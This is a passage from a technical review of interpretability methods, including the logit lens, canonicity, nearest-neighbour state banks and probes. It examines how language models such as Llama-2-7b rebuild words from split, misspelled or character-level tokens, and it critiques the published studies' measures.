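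### Words with typos

Splits like "ca" and "ts" still spell the right word. In a harder version of the test, Kaplan and colleagues added a typo to words of more than four characters by changing two characters, deleting one or inserting one. The tokenizer rarely has a token for the misspelled word, so it usually splits the word into several tokens.

| Typo | Input | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two characters changed | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
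| One deleted | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| One inserted | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

In Llama-2-7b, the lens gave the correctly spelled word for about 40% of these inputs at the best layer, again around layer 15, and for 66% of them in at least one layer.

When a correctly spelled word is split into several tokens, the model could recover it just by joining their letters. This cannot explain how it recovers a word from a typo, because the pieces of "develoment" do not spell "development" when joined, so joining them would not lead to the vector for "development". The model must have mapped the unfamiliar sequence to a known word. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a sign of an inner lexicon, a store of known words that the model uses when it combines tokens.

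The lower rate is harder to interpret because a model might fail to recognize the word, or it might recognize the word but also encode the misspelling, which could move the state away from the row for "development". Both would count as failures here. The gap between 40% and 66% is also wider than the gap for clean splits, so the layer at which the lens finds a misspelled word seems to vary more from word to word.

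### What the feed-forward blocks add

The hidden state is a running total of vectors, so one can also decode each vector separately. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the typo experiment on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, before the model adds them to the state. These outputs matched the correct word a few layers earlier than the state did.

A feed-forward output can match a word before the state does because dot products add up. If a block adds a vector f to a state a, the score of a token with row e becomes

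e · (a + f) = e · a + e · f

Suppose the state at "oment" has a score of 10 for "oment" and 2 for "development", and a feed-forward block adds 5 to the score for "development" only. Decoding the block's output alone gives "development", but decoding the updated state still gives "oment", by 10 to 7. If a later block makes the same contribution, the state gives "development" by 12 to 10. The lens on the state would therefore first show "development" after the second block, although the first block had already raised its score.

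At any one layer, the feed-forward outputs matched the right word less often than the states did, but over all layers they matched it for 70% of the words, slightly more than the 66% for states. On their project page, Kaplan and colleagues say the match occurs in only about 5% of layers, which would be one or two of the 32. The matches occur at different layers for different words, so no single layer has a high rate. Matches in the states build up because each feed-forward output is added to the state and stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

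The order of events fits the proposal by Kaplan and colleagues that feed-forward blocks produce the word, but the earlier match could also be a side effect that the state doesn't depend on. Their ablations address that question more directly by removing the blocks' outputs.

One could say a word forms at the first layer that writes something like "development" into the state, or at the first layer after which "development" outweighs everything else there. The second measure depends partly on how strong the competing vocabulary vector was at the start. If the word's last piece has a long vector, the match could come later even if the model processed the word just as quickly.

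### Does cosine similarity confirm the lens?

Kaplan and colleagues also compared their adapted logit lens with cosine similarity. They took single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split them before the suffix, so "eating" became "eat" and "ing". They then scored the state at the suffix against E with each method. The two retrieval curves were nearly identical, peaking in the middle layers and then declining. They write that this reinforces the validity of the lens.

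If we ignore normalization, the logit lens and cosine similarity can rank tokens differently only because cosine similarity divides by the length of each token's row in E. If all rows of E had the same length, both methods would give the same top token for any state.

The two methods often have to agree even when the rows differ in length. Suppose "eating" has a cosine of 0.30 with the state and the runner-up has 0.20. The lens can rank the runner-up first only if the runner-up's row is more than 1.5 times as long as the row for "eating". Near-identical curves therefore suggest that row length seldom decides the result and that a few very long rows did not distort the retrieval rate.

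The comparison can't reveal an error that both methods share. If a single dimension of the state dominates the dot product, it dominates the cosine too. If the rows of E are the wrong reference for a state in layer 20, both curves fall, and their agreement makes the fall look more trustworthy than it is. The comparison also can't show whether later layers use the match.

What we can conclude from the agreement also depends on the final normalization, which the standard logit lens applies before U. Kaplan and colleagues describe their method as the standard logit lens with E in place of U, but they do not specify whether they kept this step. In Llama-2-7b, the gain in the normalization can change how the tokens rank. If they kept the gain for the lens and took the cosine with the raw state, the curves also show that the gain made little difference. If they left it out, the comparison tests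 only whether the lengths of E's rows matter.

Leaving out the gain makes sense because the model learns it for states that are about to be multiplied by U and doesn't apply it to rows of E before the first layer. A gain suited to predicting the next token might well shrink the dimensions that identify the current one. Any replication should state whether it includes the gain, since the published retrieval rates may depend on that choice.

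The words are also a special set because the last piece is always one of the same three suffixes and the first is usually a meaningful root. A state that combined the vectors for "eat" and "ing" might land near the row for "eating" without any lookup of a stored word, because the meaning of "eating" is close to the sum of its parts. This wouldn't work for "ca" and "ts". The two scoring methods differ so little that they would probably also agree on random splits, but the suffix test alone does not establish this.

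More independent support requires a measure that doesn't use E. Kaplan and colleagues have one in the same paper, a classifier that separates real words from shuffled tokens. Its accuracy peaks at layer 13, close to the peak of the lens, but it detects only whether a sequence is a word, not which word it is.

### Words from single characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used E to study a more extreme kind of split. They split questions into single characters, so "What is natural gas?" became "W", "h", "a", "t" and so on. They tested three models tuned to follow instructions (Google's Gemma-2-9B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense.

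They call the tokens that the tokenizer would normally produce the canonical tokens. To see how many of these a model reconstructs, they multiply the state at every character by E, with no normalization, and keep the five tokens with the highest scores. They then pool these tokens over the whole question. If T is the set of canonical tokens in the question and P is the pool at a given layer, the recovery score is

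R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

or the share of canonical tokens that turn up anywhere in the pool. The table gives the range over the four question sets for the best layer of each model, along with the change in the model's accuracy when it reads characters instead of ordinary tokens.

| Model | Best recovery score | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7% to 96.8% | −3.5 to −7.8 |
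| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1% to 55.4% | −2.3 to −9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9% to 71.2% | −30.8 to −35.8 |

In Gemma, most tokens can be recovered from the early layers onward, whereas in Llama, some can be recovered in the early layers and many more after a sharp rise in the middle to late layers. Within each model, the curves were similar for all four question sets.

The recovery score is far more lenient than the retrieval rate that Kaplan and colleagues used. "What is natural gas?" has 20 characters, including spaces, so the top five tokens at each character form a pool of up to 100 different tokens, and only about five canonical tokens have to be found in it. A common word like "is" could appear among the top five at some unrelated position. The question mark is both a character and a canonical token, so it would normally count as recovered before the first layer runs.

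Yang and colleagues recognized the problem with pooling and repeated the analysis with a stricter rule that counted a token only if it appeared in the top five at one of its own characters. For "natural", this meant checking only the states at its own letters instead of all 20 positions. The scores fell slightly, but the order of the models and the shapes of their curves stayed the same. In a separate check on Gemma, they varied the number of tokens kept per position from 1 to 20, instead of always keeping 5. The scores rose with the number of tokens, but recovery began and leveled off at about the same layers.

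These checks make it unlikely that chance matches explain the main pattern. Yang and colleagues also stopped characters of the same token from attending to one another in the first five layers, and recovery fell in all three models. It should have fallen much less if most matches had come from common tokens appearing by chance.

The absolute values are less reliable. Even the stricter rule allows a match at any character of the word and at any of five ranks, whereas Kaplan and colleagues required the match to rank first at the word's last piece. The 96.8% for Gemma therefore isn't comparable to the 80% for Llama-2-7b. A simple control would be to score the pool from one question against the canonical tokens of another, which would show how high a score common words can produce by themselves.

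The best score fell from 86% for tokens of two characters to 39% for tokens of five or more in Qwen, and from 89% to 72% in Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that long tokens are harder because the model has to gather information over more characters. But short tokens also tend to be common, and common tokens are the most likely to appear in the pool by accident. Gemma's score did not decline steadily (83% for two characters, 91% for four and 82% for five or more), so neither explanation applies equally to every model.

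Gemma's curve also differs from Llama-2-7b's in that recovery stays high in the upper layers instead of falling. Using five tokens is probably not the reason, since the curve had a similar shape with one. Another possible reason is that Gemma uses the same table for E and U, so a match with a row in the upper layers may be a prediction of the next token and not a trace of the current one. A state just before "natural" could predict that word, and the pooled score would count it as recovered. The stricter rule excludes most such cases, because a state inside the word should predict its remaining letters, not the whole word. Gemma's pattern remained under that rule, so predictions are unlikely to account for much of it.

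### Recovery and performance

Across the three models, those that recover more of the canonical tokens do not handle single characters better, so recovering these tokens cannot be all that matters for understanding. Qwen recovers only about half of them at its best layer, yet its accuracy barely drops on the easier science questions. Llama recovers more, but its accuracy falls by more than 30 points on every question set.

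Yang and colleagues point out that Llama's high scores come late, perhaps too late for the remaining layers to make much use of the words. Within a model family, models with stronger early recovery do perform better. On the easier science questions, Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, and early recovery grew stronger with size. Gemma-2-2B recovered less in its early layers than Gemma-2-9B and lost 33.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the 9B model. But three models in one family and two in the other are too few to separate the effect of recovery from everything else that improves with size.

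Early recovery doesn't explain the differences between families. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had broadly similar recovery curves, but Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3. Sharing one table between E and U doesn't explain the differences either. Qwen2.5-7B recovered more in its early layers than the two smaller Qwen models, even though they share a table and it doesn't.

Models with the same score can therefore behave very differently. A model may form a word and then fail to use it, or it may represent the word in a form that E doesn't pick up. Qwen's results look more like the second case. It answers almost as many questions as before, although the lens finds only 39% of its longer tokens, so it presumably has access to more of those words than the lens reveals. Yang and colleagues also removed the recovered words from the states to test whether they matter, an experiment that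 belongs with the other tests of use.

### Words without a row

Both studies can match a representation only to tokens in the table E. If the tokenizer splits "unhappiness", the word has no row in E, so even a perfect representation of it would have no correct match. The lens would still return the highest-ranked token, perhaps "happiness" or a piece of the word, but that would be weak evidence about whether the model had combined the pieces into "unhappiness".

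The word recovery that Yang and colleagues measure has the same limit, because its targets are tokens. Given the separate letters of "northeastern", Llama-2-7b could get a perfect recovery score by reconstructing the word's four usual tokens, including "ort" and "astern", without representing the whole word.

Busigin and Pinter's measure also needs a single-token version of each word. They note that this excludes the words for which detokenization arguably matters most, including technical terms and proper names, and they call it an open question whether the process they found in split words also operates in these. It may not, because a model learns a row for "cats" from seeing it many times in training as a single token, and that row gives the pieces a target when the word is split. Training provides no such target at the input for "unhappiness".

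One can add the missing row. Kaplan and colleagues did this in order to expand a model's vocabulary. They first found a layer at which the state at the word's last piece seemed to contain the whole word. To translate that state into the format of E, they passed every existing token through the model by itself and looked for the matrix T that brought the states h(t) at that layer as close as possible to the tokens' own rows e(t):

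minimize Σ |T h(t) − e(t)|², subject to TᵀT = I

The condition on T allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. Before fitting T, they rescaled all the vectors to the same length. They then applied T to the state for the new word, rescaled the result to the typical length of a row in E, and adjusted the new rows further in a short training run.

This gives the model a usable vector for "unhappiness", but the retrieval rate still isn't a valid test, because the new row comes from the state being tested and a close match between them would be circular. The method also needs another way to decide which layer contains the word. Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes for this, which inserts the state into a new prompt and has the model spell out the word in as many tokens as necessary.

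## Comparing hidden states with one another

Both lenses need a row for the word in E or U. Comparing two hidden states requires only a second run of the model as a reference. For example, the model reads "table" once as a single token and once as "ta" and "ble", and the cosine similarity between the two states at the end of the word measures how closely the runs agree at a given layer. Neither state has to resemble a row of E or U, so the comparison still works where the model has moved its vectors into other coordinates, as long as it moves both states in the same way.

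### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter turned this comparison into a score for each split, which they call canonicity:

canonicity = cos(state at the split word's last piece, state at the intact word)

Both states come from the second-to-last layer, which is Layer 30 in Llama-2-7b, counting from 0. Every input begins with a start-of-text token, so neither state is in the first position, where cosine similarities can be abnormally high.

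They chose this layer by testing how well the cosine at each layer predicted the model's behavior. For each split, they compared the model's next-token distribution after the split word with its distribution after the intact word. In all 12 models, the cosine predicted the difference better in deeper layers, was at or near its best in the second-to-last layer, and was much less reliable in the last. In Llama-2-7b, canonicity and the KL divergence between the two distributions had a rank correlation of −0.86, where −1 would mean that higher canonicity always went with smaller divergence.

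| Splits in Llama-2-7b | Average canonicity | Same top next token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by canonicity | 0.97 | 78% | 0.09 |
| Bottom fifth | 0.65 | 24% | 1.86 |

Even in the top fifth, 22% of the splits led to a different top token. Some of these cases are probably near ties. After the intact word "gender", the most likely next token is a comma, with a probability of 10.8%. After g + ender, which has a canonicity of 0.98, the comma still comes first at 7.0%, but a hyphen follows at 6.6%. A slightly larger shift would have put the hyphen first and counted as a disagreement.

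The two splits of "advanced" differ far more. After ad + vanced, the KL divergence from the intact word's distribution is only 0.05, while after advance + d the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as in "draft" and "diet". The letters are the same, so only the split can explain the difference. "Shown" follows the same pattern, with a canonicity of 0.96 for sh + own but 0.29 for show + n, after which the most likely next token is "ights", as in "nights".

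To interpret a low score, we need to know what two different words would score. At the start of Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments, the cosine between a badly reconstructed split and the wrong intact word (err + or against "poor", for example) averaged about 0.43. The same split scored 0.48 against the right word, "error". A canonicity near 0.5 in Llama-2-7b is therefore hardly better than a mismatch, while the bottom fifth, at 0.65 on average, is still somewhat similar to the intact words.

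These figures don't transfer to other models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.2 between states from different prompts in Llama and Mistral models, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.8 would therefore be unusually high in the Llama and Mistral models but not in the Pythia model. Busigin and Pinter allowed for such differences when they paired good splits with bad ones, requiring a canonicity gap of at least 0.30 in Llama-2-7b but only 0.05 in GPT-Neo 1.3B.

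### Late readings and early formation

A canonicity of 0.97 at Layer 30 means that the two runs have nearly converged by that layer, but they may have done so much earlier. Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments indicate that the model does most of the work of combining two-piece words in the first three layers.

Computing the same cosine at every layer and taking the first high value would probably identify too late a layer, because whatever remains of the row for "ble" lowers the cosine even after the model has added everything needed for "table". The result would also depend on the threshold, which would need a separate baseline for each layer.

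Comparisons at Layer 30 have a different problem, because the states there are nearly ready to predict the next token. "Monday" and "Tuesday" have similar continuations, so their late states may be similar too. If a split "Monday" produced the state for "Tuesday", it could still get a high canonicity. A stricter test would compare the split word's state with the states of thousands of intact words and check whether the same word ranked as the most similar. The share of split words that passed would be a retrieval rate that doesn't depend on E.

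A low cosine at Layer 30 is also ambiguous. The model may never have formed "advanced" from advance + d, or it may have formed the word in an early layer before the final d came to dominate the prediction.

### Differently tokenized code

Code offers a more natural test than artificial splits, because programmers can write the same instruction with different spacing or names, and a tokenizer may split each version differently. If someone adds a space after the dot in ".factorial", the tokens change from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and "factorial", but the program does the same thing.

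Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, applied 24 rewriting rules of this kind, 6 for names and 18 for spacing, to Java and Python programs. They compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's hidden states at the last token of each changed stretch before and after the rewrite. The cosine similarity started near zero at the input, rose, leveled off in the middle layers for most rules, and fell again at the last layer. We would expect this pattern if the model gradually converted the two versions into a common form and then shifted to predicting the next token.

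Part of the rise could come from an offset that all states share. Li and colleagues don't report the cosine between unrelated pieces of code, which would show how large that part is. But an offset is unlikely to explain the whole curve, because the cosine stayed low in the middle layers for two spacing rules, and a shared offset should have raised it there too.

One of these two rules puts a space inside empty parentheses, and the other puts one between a closing parenthesis and a dot. Li and colleagues infer that the model treats the two versions as different in meaning, and they link the low cosines to the rules that disrupt models most. Their results only partly support this link, because the rule for empty parentheses is among the three they identify as most disruptive (apart from two catch-all rules), but the other rule is not.

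Another possible explanation is that the model saw too few examples of the rewritten forms to learn that they are equivalent to the originals. Li and colleagues counted how often each form occurs in code on GitHub. For these two rules, the rewritten form was only about 0.06% to 0.14% as common as the original, the lowest ratios of any rule they counted.

A high cosine similarity between hidden states in the middle layers did not guarantee the same final result. On average across the rewrite rules, rewriting changed whether the model's answer was correct in 6.09% of the affected programs. For the naming rules, the figure was 10.57% when the rewrite changed how the tokenizer split a name and 6.58% when it did not.

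### Closer states, more different outputs

Ambiguous words allow the reverse test, in which the token stays the same but its meaning changes. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states of one word in two sentences. The words include homonyms such as "bank" and words that have acquired a newer sense, such as "mouse". Dropping pairs whose next-token predictions were too similar (a KL divergence of 0.5 or less) left 242 to 260 pairs for each model.

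At each layer, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two states and the KL divergence between the next-token distributions that the logit lens gave for them. The table gives their results for homonyms.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
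| Llama-3.2-3B | cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | KL rank | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | KL rank | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages, and the others are medians. For the two larger models, Scott and colleagues reported the KL values as ranks from 0 to 1 because some were infinite. In all three models, the states were closer together in the late layers than in the middle ones, but the decoded predictions were further apart. Words like "mouse" showed the same pattern.

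Scott and colleagues then tested whether the late states still held the difference. Using matched sentences, they copied the state at the ambiguous word from one context into the other and ran the remaining layers. After a swap in the late layers, 93% to 97% of the ten most likely tokens matched those of the context that supplied the state, compared with 23% to 41% after a swap in the early layers. The late states therefore still held the distinction, although the test becomes easy to pass near the output. If the prediction comes from the same position, replacing the state after the last layer must reproduce the other context's prediction exactly.

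It is less clear whether the distances measure differences in meaning. These models process text from left to right, so the state at "pen" is identical in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". Scott and colleagues kept this pair for all three models. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the state at "bank" can reflect only "The" and "bank", because "river" comes later. Any distance between this state and the state at "bank" in another sentence must come from differences in the text before the word. The finding therefore better supports a claim about one word in two contexts than a claim about two senses of that word.

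A control experiment in Llama-3.2-3B also suggests that the late decline is not specific to ambiguous words. Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". These distances were much smaller at every layer, but they also rose and then fell, with medians of 0.113 in the early layers, 0.223 in the middle layers and 0.190 in the late layers.

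### How a small angle changes the output

Cosine similarity counts a difference between two states equally in every direction, but the output depends much more on some directions than on others. Suppose a model has states of 4,096 entries and an RMSNorm with every gain equal to 1. Each normalized state then has a length of 64. If two such states have a cosine of 0.99, the distance between them is

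64 × √(2 × (1 − 0.99)) ≈ 9

If this difference points straight from one token's row of U toward another's, and the rows are one unit apart, the gap between the two tokens' logits changes by about 9, which multiplies the odds between them by more than 8,000. If the difference is nearly at right angles to all the lines between rows, the output barely changes, even though the cosine is the same.

Late layers can therefore reduce the angle between two contexts' hidden states while making their predictions very different. Adding enough shared content to both states reduces the angle, and turning the difference between them toward directions that U is sensitive to makes the predictions diverge.

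The KL divergence may also grow because the hidden states get longer. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state directly by U, without the final normalization, so longer states give larger logits and more extreme probabilities. States tend to get longer with depth because each layer adds to them. With a vocabulary of two tokens, suppose one state favors the first token by one logit and the other favors the second by one. The KL divergence is 0.46. If both states become ten times as long, it rises to 10, although the cosine between them hasn't changed. Missing normalization seems a plausible explanation because the GPT-2 average of 16.45 is so much larger than the 1.86 that Busigin and Pinter found for their worst splits.

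Even so, the arithmetic shows that hidden states separated by a small angle can produce very different outputs, and the swaps show that the late states still carry the difference. It is unclear how much of the steady rise through the layers would remain after normalization.

This doesn't conflict with the correlation of −0.86. Busigin and Pinter compared many pairs at the same layer, where the closer pair usually gave the more similar output. Scott and colleagues followed pairs from layer to layer, while the typical angle between unrelated states was also changing. They did not subtract a baseline for this change, but they cite earlier work that found unrelated states in this type of model to be most alike in the middle layers. That similarity would tend to reduce the distances in the middle layers, where they found the largest ones. It would also help raise the TokDrift similarities there,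 so a baseline matters more for that curve than for theirs.

### Searching a bank of hidden states

The comparisons so far start with two states that should match. The LatentLens method instead searches a large bank of states for the ones closest to a given state. Krojer and colleagues developed it for vision-language models, which convert image patches into vectors, called visual tokens, and pass these to a language model alongside the text. A visual token has no row in E or U.

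To build the bank, Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short image descriptions through the language model. They stored up to 20 states for each vocabulary token at each of eight layers, along with the phrase each came from. They compared the state of a visual token with every stored state by cosine similarity and took the five nearest. An image patch that shows part of a tower might match the state at "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

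The researchers tested 15 models, nine of which they assembled from three language models and three image encoders. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 84.4% of 1,020 examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

Averaged over all models and layers, the judge accepted the words for 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with cosine similarity to E, and 24% with the logit lens. Low scores with the two vocabulary lenses were therefore often due to their reference vectors rather than a lack of recognizable content in the states.

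The 68% is generous because a word also counted if it named something elsewhere in the image or a loosely related idea. When the part that connects images to the language model had trained for only 100 steps, about 12% of tokens still passed. In another experiment, Krojer and colleagues trained this part only to locate objects at the top or bottom of an image. About 38% of tokens passed, but by matching a few generic words such as "upper" and "background".

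The bank's contents may also explain part of the lead over the other lenses. The bank consists of image descriptions, so almost any neighbor is a plausible word for a picture, whereas E and U also contain word fragments and pieces of computer code. Krojer and colleagues reduced the bank to 1% of its size and still got 67% on three models, compared with 72% for the full bank, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the contents, because the smaller bank also consisted of captions.

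A nearest-neighbor search can also return the same few states, called hubs, for almost every query. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) warns that hubs can appear when researchers compare representations inside language models. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that hubs had caused large drops in the share of accepted tokens in three of their models. Standardizing each dimension removed the drops, and the share then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across the layers.

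### The tuned lens on images

A better decoder might have improved on the logit lens's results. In an appendix, Krojer and colleagues tried the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction to the state at each layer before multiplying it by U. They trained the corrections on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images and tested the tuned lens on four of their models. The table gives the percentage of visual tokens with an accepted description.

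| Language model and image encoder | Tuned lens | Logit lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SigLIP | 8.9 | 7.1 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, DINOv2 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, SigLIP | 7.4 | 10.8 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B, CLIP | 25.2 | 34.3 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens improved the results slightly in one model and made them worse in the other three. In the OLMo model, it improved the results in the early layers but lowered them by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

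The tuned lens may have failed because it learns to reproduce the model's final output at the same position. Krojer and colleagues trained their vision-language models only to predict caption tokens, so nothing taught the models to produce a sensible output at an image patch for the lens to match. In ordinary text, a language model learns to predict the next token at every position, so this failure is weak evidence about how the tuned lens handles words.

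### From images back to text

The most useful feature that carries over to text is the ability to describe words that have no row in E. A state in the bank can come from the last token of a multi-token word, and the phrase stored with it then supplies the whole word. Krojer and colleagues recover "belfry" this way from the tokens "b", "elf" and "ry".

The advantage over the logit lens may not carry over so easily. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) applied a version of the method to models that process both speech and text. They built their bank from ordinary text by averaging each word's states at each layer. They then measured how often a spoken word's written form appeared among the ten best matches at any layer and any position within the word.

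| Model and type of speech | Logit lens | Bank of text states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, short synthetic prompts | 61.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, natural speech | 71.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, short synthetic prompts | 32.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, natural speech | 40.8% | 43.6% |

The bank did better on the synthetic prompts, but on natural speech it did much worse than the logit lens in the Llama model. Sternberg and colleagues scored only the first token of each word, so their results don't show how well either method detects a word made of several tokens. LatentLens may not be the best available method even for images. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) repeated the comparison on four models and found that another decoder did as well or better.

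The layer of the nearest neighbor is also a poor guide to how far the model has processed a token. Visual tokens often matched text states from layer 8 or 16 before the language model had processed them. Krojer and colleagues suggest that these vectors arrive in a form that text tokens reach only after several layers. Text tokens changed much faster than visual tokens. Their cosine similarity with their own starting vectors often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions they found affect what the models do.

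A visual token has no spelling, so a match with "clocks" has to come from the content of the image. But the state at the last piece of "unhappiness" could match other occurrences of the word simply because it records the same three pieces. To rule out this explanation, a researcher could remove every word containing "appiness" from the bank and look at the nearest remaining states. If those states came from "misery" and "sadness", shared pieces could not explain the match.

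## Trained probes

A probe learns its reference vectors from labeled examples, whereas the lenses and nearest-neighbor searches compare a hidden state with vectors the model already uses or produces. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on text, stores the hidden state h at chosen positions after one layer, and labels each state with a property, such as which token came before. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the language model's, until the correct label tends to score highest. The researcher then measures how often the correct label scores highest on states left out of training.

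Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, so probes can still work when the representation rotates between layers in ways that would make the logit lens fail. A probe can find information in any linear format, including one that the model never uses. For example, a probe could decode a word from one direction of the state even if neither U nor any later layer used that direction.

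A successful probe also doesn't show that the model has combined its inputs. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), small recurrent networks read sequences of six numbers, and six probes recovered the numbers from a single final state, almost perfectly in the simplest networks. That state could just store the six numbers separately.

### Telling words from nonwords

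Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the state at the last token differs between real words and nonwords, which are meaningless sequences of tokens. They took 10,000 English words from the Gutenberg corpus of books. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits just over half of these into two tokens and most of the rest into three. They made nonwords such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic" by shuffling the tokens while keeping each one in its usual position, so the "ing" of "directing" could end a nonword but not begin one.

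The classifier is a nearest-neighbor method, not a linear probe, and has no weights to train. It stores 80% of the states with their labels, then classifies each remaining state using the labels of the four stored states closest to it by straight-line distance. Because the two groups are the same size, guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Accuracy was close to 50% in the first layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed the same trend. In Llama-2-7b, accuracy fell only slightly after layer 20, whereas the retrieval rate with the input-embedding lens began to fall after layer 15. The classifier gets new examples at every layer, so it can adapt to a change of coordinates that the lens can't. This is some evidence that the lens retrieves fewer words in later layers partly because their format changes, although the classifier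 doesn't identify the word.

Because of the shuffling, both groups contain the same pieces in the same places, so the classifier can't succeed just by learning that "ing" is common in real words. In another comparison, Kaplan and colleagues used made-up words from the ARC Nonword Database, which look plausible to people. The classifier did even better on that comparison, so the shuffled nonwords are the harder test.

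A model could also pass by recognizing tokens that often occur together, without treating them as words. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, such as the "h" in "unhappiness". That token also often follows the ones before it, but accuracy was only 61%. So a familiar sequence of tokens isn't enough to produce the 89%.

But this control doesn't correct for how familiar the complete sequence is. "Un", "h" and "appiness" occur together in ordinary text, while a shuffled triple almost never does, and the model can't detect this difference before the last piece. A model that only tracked how often the whole sequence had appeared in its training data would therefore also do badly at "h" and well at "appiness". The score at "h" should also be low because the first two pieces of a nonword may also begin a real word, so at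 that point there is often no right answer.

The classifier's mistakes fit either explanation. It tended to reject rare words, such as "Unitarianism", and to accept nonwords that resemble real ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon lacks some rare words, but the classifier may also have rejected these words because their token sequences are unfamiliar.

### Token erasure

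To find out what happens to the pieces themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens from a single hidden state. They used a separate probe for each combination of layer and offset, and each probe gave a score to every token in the vocabulary. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens sampled from the Pile, a large text collection.

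They then tested the probes on the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and on names in factual prompts that the model completed correctly. At most positions, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell gradually across the layers. At the last token of a word or name, accuracy on both fell sharply within the early layers. For example, the probes could no longer read "Star", or even "Wars" itself, from the state at "Wars". When a name was a single token, the probes could still read the previous token almost perfectly. Feucht and colleagues call the sharp drop token erasure and take it as a sign of the model combining tokens into a unit. They found it in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

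The drop may have occurred because the probes saw too few names in training. Feucht and colleagues counted how often the test sequences occurred in the training sample, and the median was zero for both names and other sequences. The drop remained when they removed the few non-name sequences that occurred often. They also argue that poorly trained probes would fail on the first and middle pieces of names too. This argument is weaker, because elsewhere they describe a milder drop at those pieces.

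To find out which sequences a model treats as units, they turned erasure into a score. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where δ(t, i) is the drop between layers 1 and 9, counting from 0, in the probability that a probe reading the state at t gives to the correct token at t + i. The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). The sign is plus if the token at t + i lies inside the sequence and minus if it lies before it.

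Suppose a text contains "in long silences", and the tokenizer splits "silences" into "sil" and "ences". With invented probabilities, the score works out like this:

| State at | Token to name | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ences | ences | 0.95 | 0.15 | +0.80 |
| ences | sil | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| ences | long | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| sil | long | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
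| sil | in | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The contributions add up to 1.25, and dividing by 5 gives 0.25. The minus signs make the method less likely to cut a word short. If it scored only the last two pieces of "Cal", "g", "ary", the loss of "Cal" at "g" would lower the score.

Because of the minus signs, the score also rises when tokens before the word become easier to read between the two layers, so the highest scores don't measure erasure alone. Even if "ences" and "sil" became completely unreadable, they could contribute at most 2, which gives a score of 0.4. Yet "storm", also two tokens, averaged 0.716. By the published formula, most of the excess must come from tokens before "storm" that became easier to read.

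Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence in 500 Wikipedia articles, divided each article into the highest-scoring sequences that didn't overlap, and kept those that appeared more than once. For Llama-2-7b, this produced about 1,800 sequences, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. But they covered only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, about 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists" or "by per capita income".

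Llama-2-7b may have formed more of these words than the 1.6% that the method recovered. The method discards any word that it picks out only once, and it passes over a word when a higher-scoring sequence overlaps it. Recall also depended heavily on the layer, falling from 1.6% with layer 9 to between 0.2% and 0.3% with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21. The averaged probe curves are much better evidence of erasure than the recovered vocabulary.

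### Is the information gone?

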